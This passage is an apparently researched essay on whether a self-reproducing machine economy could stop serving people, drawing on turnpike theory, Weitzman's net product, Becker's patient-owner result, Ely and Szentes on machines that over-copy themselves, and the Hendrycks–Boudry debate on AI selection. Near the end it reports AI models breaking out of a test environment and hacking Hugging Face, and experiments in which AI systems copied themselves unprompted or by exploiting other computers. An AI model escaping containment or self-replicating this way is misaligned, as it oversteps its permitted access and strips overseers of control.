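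Prices wouldn't help much either. Tsukui (1966), in *Turnpike Theorem in a Generalized Dynamic Input-Output System*, proved that shadow prices stay close to von Neumann's prices, just as quantities stay close to his proportions. Keeler (1970), in *A Twisted Turnpike*, let production methods change over time and still found conditions under which the range of prices compatible with efficient growth shrinks toward zero.

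*Classical Turnpike Theory and the Economics of Forestry* (Khan and Piazza, 2009) gives a more familiar example, a planner who takes over a forest and must pass it to future generations as he received it. If he has enough time, he can rearrange the forest to yield the most timber it can sustain, keep it that way for most of the period, and restore it before he hands it over. Khan and Piazza find this reassuring, because a planner who changes the original forest isn't necessarily betraying his trust. But a visitor in the middle years would see only a timber plantation and couldn't tell whether the planner meant to restore anything.

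Most people can't wait 30 years for everything they want. HET Website's *Optimal Growth* explains that when people care about consumption throughout a long plan, the plan stays close to the steady state that is best for consumption. That steady state then replaces von Neumann's fastest growth path as the turnpike, and the consumption appears in the accounts every year. So it would be easy to distinguish an economy that feeds people from a machine-only economy. It would be harder if the owners claimed that they would consume later. To check that claim, we would have to find out who was legally entitled to the final stock and whether they could enforce that right.

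### GDP and net product

GDP can rise with no consumption as long as investment grows every year, so it doesn't settle the question. The steel and robot companies' net output, for example, would rise from 260 in the first year to about 2,400 in the eleventh. This isn't Ghost GDP, since the companies could be buying everything they made.

GDP also doesn't deduct wear and tear. If upkeep on Korinek's island means replacing worn-out machines, its GDP is twice as high with 1,200 machines as with 300. But replacements use up everything the 1,200 machines produce, so net product, which is GDP minus wear and tear, is zero. With 300 machines, net product is 300.

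Economists would say that 1,200 machines are too many. The golden rule is the capital stock that allows the highest consumption an economy can sustain forever, which on the island is 300 machines. Ray's *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality* discusses a well-known theorem that an economy which stays above the golden rule forever is inefficient, because it could consume more at some point without ever consuming less. Scrapping 900 of the 1,200 machines would free 300 a year for consumption, but this would be an improvement only if somebody wanted the extra consumption.

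Net product is therefore a better guide than GDP, and the American economist Martin Weitzman gave it a precise meaning. Weitzman (1976), in *On the Welfare Significance of National Product in a Dynamic Economy*, showed that under certain conditions it stands in for all future consumption. Mukoyama (2021), in *Weitzman (1976)*, gives a short derivation. Net product is defined as:

net product = consumption + value of net investment

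In a competitive economy where people discount the future at a constant rate, this total equals a weighted average of consumption from now on, with later years counting for less. Investment belongs in the total because it makes later consumption possible.

Suppose an economy has capital of 2,000 that earns 5% a year, and people discount the future at 5%. Its net product is 100, however people split it between consumption and investment. The table shows what happens if they consume a fixed share and reinvest the rest, with growth compounding continuously.

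| Consumption now | Growth per year | Years until consumption passes 100 | Weighted average of future consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1% | 22 | 100 |
| 10 | 4.5% | 51 | 100 |
| 1 | 4.95% | 93 | 100 |
| 0 | 5% | never | 0 |

Weitzman's result holds in the first three rows, even when people consume almost nothing for decades, because their patience pays off later. It fails completely in the last row. Mukoyama's derivation assumes that income, discounted back to today, dwindles to nothing in the very distant future. That is true as long as income grows more slowly than the discount rate. With no consumption, it grows at the full 5% and the discounted value never falls. Without the assumption, the equation has another term:

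net product = weighted average of future consumption + discounted value of income in the infinitely distant future

In the last row, the first term is zero and the second is 100, so all of net product represents consumption that never happens. A statistician with only one year's accounts could easily tell that consumption was zero that year, but not whether it would stay at zero.

Net product can still be interpreted more loosely, as a measure of how much an economy could consume. *On the Welfare Significance of Green Accounting as Taught by Parable* (Weitzman and Löfgren, 1997) describes a version that also subtracts environmental damage, and treats it as a measure of an economy's "future power to consume". An economy that reinvests everything has that power, since its owners could start consuming 100 a year whenever they liked. People who own the machines have this power even if they never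 use it, but the same 100 gives people no such power if non-human owners hold everything and no court would enforce a person's claim.

Other economists doubt that net product measures welfare even in ordinary economies. Dasgupta (2008), in *The Welfare Economic Theory of Green National Accounts*, argues that the right index is comprehensive wealth, the value of all capital assets at shadow prices that reflect their contribution to social well-being. If only human well-being counted and no person would ever benefit from the machines, each machine's shadow price would be zero, and so would the wealth of an economy with a trillion of them. That seems right, but market prices would give a different result, because a robot would still sell for 8 tonnes of steel. Statisticians would have to decide whose well-being counted before they could calculate comprehensive wealth.

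In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) expects prices to stop reflecting benefits well before people disappear from the market. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a large share of valuable mental work. If it makes a useful digital service almost free, the price will understate the benefit. A scarce input can also be expensive even though its use makes people worse off. This would happen if a machine fund outbid hungry people for farmland. Ruan would keep prices, profit and GDP as partial signals and judge an economy by how far it helps people and communities flourish. This approach is sensible, but the theory is not yet specific enough to produce a number, and for now it covers only people and the planet.

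### Disneyland without children

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what such an economy would be worth. He imagined a society more technologically advanced and intricate than anything on Earth today, but with no one in it who was conscious or whose welfare mattered morally. He called it "a Disneyland with no children". According to *Superintelligence 18*, a summary written for an online reading group, this could happen if artificial minds replaced people and consciousness was not the most effective way for those minds to earn wages. Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that many possible futures seemed to converge on this outcome, although he thought it more likely that a single power would take control first.

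GDP in Bostrom's society could be enormous. The usual reason for thinking the output would still be worthless is that goods matter only because of what they do for somebody. People who think knowledge or beauty has value even if nobody experiences it reject this. They might find something to admire in a lifeless civilisation that proved theorems, though it would be much harder to find anything to admire in one that only piled up steel.

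This conclusion could change if the machines had experiences. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that machines with conscious experiences, desires and the ability to reason and make their own decisions could have moral status. It adds that human biology limits how much joy people can feel and how many children they can have, and that these limits may be looser for digital minds. A machine-only economy might then contain far more well-being than ours. Ruan excludes machines for now but accepts that credible evidence of sentience would require economists to reconsider whose flourishing counts.

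If the 1,200 machines on Korinek's island were conscious and their upkeep gave them decent lives, that upkeep would be consumption, as a person's food is. The 900 machines that looked like overbuilding would be 900 more inhabitants. Keeping only 300 machines would allow each of them 2 units instead of 1, so we would have to decide whether a few comfortable lives were better than many bare ones. Economists face the same choice when they compare human populations of different sizes, and the golden rule doesn't resolve it because the rule is based only on how much is left after upkeep.

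The experiences might also be bad, in which case a growing economy would be worse than an idle one. Buyers would have no reason to find out. If two robots did the same work for the same upkeep, they would sell for the same amount of steel, even if one of them was miserable.

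## What competition would favour

The last of the five premises is that competition does not bring the economy back to serving people. Competition could affect people in two ways. Owners who save more or invest better gain a larger share of the wealth, and machines that copy themselves more become a larger share of all machines. Either can happen without the other. A fund with perfectly obedient robots could outgrow every human owner, and robots that copied themselves too often could ruin human owners even if no such fund existed.

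### The most patient owner

In 1928 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, published *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, about how much of its income a nation should save. He also conjectured that if some families cared more about the future than others, society would split into two classes, with the thrifty enjoying everything they could want and the rest living at subsistence.

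The economist Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. Each household in his model lives forever, like a family line, discounts the future at its own constant rate, and can't borrow against its wages. Suppose the most patient household discounts at 3% a year and all the others at 5%. As long as capital earns more than 3%, the most patient household wants to save more, and the extra capital lowers the return. Once the return is below 5%, the others would rather spend their savings than wait. In the model's long-run steady state, capital earns 3%, the most patient household owns all of it, and everyone else lives on wages.

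A machine-only economy pays no wages, so impatient owners would have no income once they had spent their capital. The two-fund example works the same way, with the machine fund as the patient household, except that the return in that example never falls.

Real families rarely stay patient for long, because heirs divide fortunes and spend them. A software fund could apply the same saving rule for centuries, so it would resemble Becker's household more closely than any family does. The result also assumes that property is safe. Even a patient owner has good reason to spend her capital now if she expects somebody to seize it.

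### Investors who predict well

Becker's households know what their capital will earn. When returns are uncertain, an owner can also lose wealth by betting badly. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that if all investors save the same share of their wealth, the survivors are those who spread their bets in proportion to the true odds. An investor with accurate beliefs could still lose out by being too cautious or too bold.

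Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley in 2006, found conditions under which attitudes to risk stop mattering. Investors have to choose their own saving as well as their bets, markets have to let them trade on every possible event, and the economy's total resources can't grow without limit. Each owner then has a handicap:

handicap = discount rate + average error in beliefs

The owner with the smallest handicap, meaning discount rate plus forecasting error, ends up with nearly everything. Suppose a mine has an even chance of flooding each year, but one investor believes the chance is 60%. Her error, by the standard measure of relative entropy, is about 0.02, which is equivalent to discounting the future by another 2% a year. If she discounts at 1%, her handicap is 3%, and she will lose out to someone who discounts at 2% but knows the odds.

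AI systems that forecast better than people could therefore increase their share of wealth relative to equally patient human owners. People could defend themselves by holding a little of everything at market prices, as an index fund does, instead of betting against better forecasters. Kulveit doubted this would be possible while technology was transforming the economy. People could also hire an AI adviser if they could find a loyal one.

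The conditions are demanding. If investors can't trade on every event, those with wrong beliefs sometimes win, for instance because groundless optimism makes them save more. And a self-reproducing economy might grow very fast for a long time, in which case tastes matter again:

growth of an owner's consumption = (return − discount rate) ÷ speed at which extra consumption loses its appeal

An owner's speed is how quickly extra consumption loses value to her. At a return of 25% and a discount rate of 1%, an owner with a speed of 1 lets her consumption grow by 24% a year. An owner with a speed of 2 prefers to consume more sooner, so her consumption grows by only 12% a year and her share of the wealth shrinks. A machine that valued its millionth tonne of steel as much as its first would have a speed of zero and would put off spending for as long as it could.

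Nothing in this work suggests that markets would restore people's economic role once they had lost their wealth. Patience and good forecasts help owners grow the capital they already have, so they wouldn't help a person who has none. The fifth premise is therefore fairly safe if the fourth is true and human ownership has lapsed.

### Does it help to have no plan?

Critch's claim about companies that plan only to acquire more resources matters more if people still own something. In the discussion of his production web, he argued that such companies tend to beat those that value something for its own sake, such as people having good relationships with their children.

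Paul Christiano replied that preserving human values would reduce efficiency very little, even over cosmological time. The turnpike results support him, since the best plan for butlers and the best plan for steel looked almost identical for 20 years. A patient owner who wants children to be happy can build mines now and pay for schools later. A company with no plan has no advantage over such an owner, because the advantage comes from not spending, and the owner can also put off spending.

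People have to eat in the meantime, but that needn't push them out of the economy either. In the two-fund example, people let their spending grow with their wealth. If they had kept it at the first year's 12.5, their share would have settled at 33%. At a 25% return, spending 12.5 a year forever is equivalent to giving up 50 of their original 100 at the start and letting the other 50 grow as fast as the machine fund.

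Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but he worried that in the early years, companies that ignored human values might pull ahead because their owners had failed to agree on restraint. This worry is reasonable because supporting people would take a large share of output at first. Most output now goes to consumption, and no government could cut consumption to almost nothing for a decade and expect to stay in office.

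Patience works as a reply to Critch only where property is secure. Christiano himself mentioned the danger of war between blocs that save at different rates. Suppose two blocs start at the same size. If one reinvests its whole surplus and grows by 25% a year while the other looks after its citizens and grows by 20%, the first will be more than twice as large after 20 years. The second could still do very well if the first respected its borders, but it might not survive an attack long enough to enjoy what it had saved.

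### A race to the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson studied a case with no secure property. He imagined colonists spreading from star to star, where nobody owns a star until someone gets there. At each stop, they decide how long to stay, how many ships to send out and how fast to send them.

Suppose every journey takes 100 years. Some colonists spend 20 years at each star preparing the next ships, while others spend 50 because they also build cities and enjoy them. After 6,000 years, the hurried colonists have completed 50 stages and the others 40. Everyone at the frontier then descends from the hurried colonists, even if most of the original colonists preferred cities. After many more stages, the colonists at the frontier behave as if reaching the next star were the only thing that mattered.

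Colonists would also have little reason to conserve what they found. If burning up most of a star system's resources let ships leave slightly sooner, colonists who did it would outrun those who refused. An owner who plans to reinvest now and spend later can keep up with everyone else, but doing so may use up whatever she meant to spend.

Murphy's property rights in space would help only if somebody could enforce a claim to a star before anyone had reached it. Courts and governments already cover nearly all the land on Earth, so the race is a better model there for unclaimed resources such as the deep seabed than for a steelworks.

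### Machines that make too many machines

Even if people owned everything, selection among machines could hurt them. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which people own all the firms and all the electricity. Machines use electricity to make consumer goods and new machines, and they wear out after one round of production. Software controls how each machine divides its output between the two, and each machine copies its software onto every machine it makes. People can't edit the software, but they decide how much electricity each machine gets and can unplug it.

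To put invented numbers on this, suppose there are 100 units of electricity and

output = 4 × machines × electricity ÷ (machines + electricity)

| Machines | Output | Needed to replace the machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People do best with 100 machines, each of which makes one copy of itself and one unit of consumer goods. With 300, replacing machines uses the entire output, as upkeep did when Korinek's island had 1,200 machines.

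Suppose a software error produces a machine that makes 1.1 copies of itself and 0.9 units of consumer goods. If machines and consumer goods both sell for 1, its owner still earns 2 and has no reason to mind. Buyers can't tell faulty machines from normal ones, so they give both the same amount of electricity. The faulty type multiplies by 1.1 each generation, so it would be a thousand times as common after about 73 generations.

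As the machines multiply, there is less electricity for each. Growth stops at 300 machines, when each can make only one unit of output and uses it to copy itself. This outcome is stable because a machine programmed to make more copies lacks the electricity to do so, and one that makes some consumer goods leaves less than one copy of itself and dies out. The price of both machines and electricity is then zero, and the people who own them have nothing to consume.

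Perfect transparency can prevent this, because buyers who can read the software can refuse to pay anything for machines of the faulty type. The owner of a faulty machine can then sell only the 0.9 of consumer goods, which is less than the unit of electricity needed to run it costs (1 in this example), so he unplugs it. Even with transparency, the fault would still spread if buyers recognised the faulty machines and paid full price for them anyway.

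The most surprising result is that almost perfect transparency isn't enough. Ely and Szentes suppose that buyers see an imprecise reading of how many copies the seller's machine made, and that any reading within the normal range fetches the normal price. If buyers scrap every copy that comes with an abnormal reading, then:

lasting copies per machine = copies made × chance of a normal reading

As a fault gets smaller, the chance of detecting it falls much faster than the advantage it gives in copying, so a small enough fault can always spread. The table shows which fault spreads fastest at two levels of precision, assuming that the chance of a measuring error falls steadily with its size and reaches zero at the largest possible error.

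| Largest measuring error | Copies the faulty machine makes | Chance of detection | Generations to become 1,000 times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.5% | about 1,400 |
| 0.01 | 1.0001 | 0.005% | about 138,000 |

Making measurement ten times as precise slows the fault's spread a hundredfold but doesn't stop it. If a generation takes a year, 138,000 generations is plenty of time to invent a better test, but if machines copy themselves daily, it is less than 400 years. The theorem shows which way the economy would go, but not how soon.

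It also depends on the largest measuring errors being extremely rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would have a 5% chance of catching the machine that makes 1.01 copies. It would then leave only about 0.96 lasting copies, and the fault would die out. So a test could work if a slightly faulty machine had a real chance of failing it.

Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post about an earlier draft, suggests that rising costs might stop the machines from multiplying. The model already includes rising costs, because the supply of electricity is fixed, but they only determine where the process ends. The post also proposes better contracts between people and machines. That might help with AI agents that respond to rewards, but the machines in the model have no goals, so a contract can't give them an incentive.

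The assumption that machines install their own software most deserves scrutiny, because a firm could load each new machine from a master copy that engineers had checked. Ely and Szentes begin with a version in which firms decide how to divide the output, and in that version the market reaches the best arrangement for people.

Consumers might also become worse at telling firms what they want. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that AI shopping agents will sometimes choose badly. In a large market, random, independent mistakes cancel out. But if the agents share a bias, for example toward certain marketplaces, prices stop reflecting people's preferences. Competition would then reward firms for selling what the agents tend to choose rather than what people want.

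### Breeding or going feral

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion without a model of prices. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that companies will have to rely more and more on AI to stay competitive, and that the AI systems people copy most are likely to be dangerous. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he co-wrote, bases this on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, pass on their characteristics, and spread at different rates. AI systems meet all three, and in nature this kind of selection often produces selfish behaviour, such as lions killing cubs. Hendrycks compares people's future position to that of gorillas, which are in danger from human plans even though few people want to harm them.

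Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that dog breeding meets the same three conditions. Breeders prevent aggressive dogs from reproducing, and they have produced many gentle and obedient animals. The outcome therefore depends on who controls reproduction and what they select for. At present, engineers decide which AI systems to develop and release, and customers decide which to buy, so a system that disobeyed its users would have few successors.

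Hendrycks could answer that competition forces companies to select for other traits. But Boudry and Friederich note that airlines have competed for decades while flying has become much safer, partly because passengers and regulators insist on safety. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domestication makes AI safe, since an army could breed AI to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI would be very dangerous if it "went feral", reproducing without human supervision.

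By this standard, Ely and Szentes' machines are already partly feral, because they control how many copies they make, even though people control the electricity. This is why a market with only human customers can still go wrong.

*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by the Hungarian biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the Belgian AI researcher Luc Steels, makes a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They doubted that the comparison with farm animals was reassuring, because farmers select for things like milk and fur, which don't make an animal harder to control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which might. They also argued that when anyone can download and modify a model, thousands of users with different aims decide which versions spread.

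In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that thousands of independent breeders also produced today's dogs and crops, and that a variety of aims makes it less likely that all AI will turn out selfish. He adds that chess programs became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. The point about variety is good, but the chess example is weak because a chess program can only play chess. A reader of Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, cited a more relevant case from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The case doesn't support Hendrycks' theory, because those models weren't a product of blind evolution, but it does show that developers can lose control of a capable system without having selected it for selfishness.

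In July 2026 the debate turned to testing. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, which may not reveal a rare but catastrophic failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Boudry answers that breeders always judged animals by outward traits, without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a company's mistake about an AI can spread much further than a dog breeder's one bad litter, because the company may install the AI in a million places.

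For a self-reproducing economy, the more important question is who would select the robots. By Boudry and Friederich's argument, selection would favour robots that serve people as long as people buy the robots or own the companies that do. If steel mills run by software bought all the robots, they would select robots that were good at making steel. Those robots could be docile, obey the mills' every instruction, and still do nothing for people. The fifth premise therefore requires only that the customers who choose among machines have no interest in people, not that the machines be selfish.

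### Exact copying, regulation and a single owner

Selection can't change the goals of machines if every copy has the same ones. A company can compare each copy of a program with the original and delete any that differ. Exact copying would block the process in Ely and Szentes' model, which starts with a copying error. But it would preserve bad goals as well as good ones, and AI systems that started out with different goals would still compete.

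Perfect copying would also not stop goals from shifting during upgrades, because a new model is not a copy of the old one. Boudry and Friederich expect AI to change mostly in large, deliberate steps, often using ideas from competitors, and goals could shift at each step. A sufficiently advanced AI might design its own successors to prevent this. Boudry and Friederich think such an AI would hardly leave its future to blind selection, but whether that would be good for people depends on the goals it was protecting.

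Regulation can change which machines are profitable, as it did in aviation. Regulation is easier when there are only a few places to inspect. Nuclear inspectors can watch uranium enrichment plants, and a government could similarly inspect robot factories. Software is harder to regulate because AI has so many uses and anyone with a suitable computer can copy it.

Boudry and his critics both support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. According to Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and his co-authors want central human control of AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", because they think partial control works like a weak dose of antibiotics, which kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Boudry instead expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has never produced a true catastrophe.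 Either way, regulators would need to know which systems to control. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes assessing both how capable a model is and whether the whole system around it can evolve.

A single owner of every mine and factory would end selection among owners. It could support people generously without worrying about a rival that saved more. It would also have a better reason than a competing firm to look for machines that made too many copies, because it couldn't sell the extra ones and would bear the whole loss. But if it didn't care about people, no competitor could win customers by treating people better. And it would keep its monopoly only as far as it could enforce its orders. Ships bound for another star would be years out of reach, and if the owner ordered them to turn back, only the crews that disobeyed would arrive.
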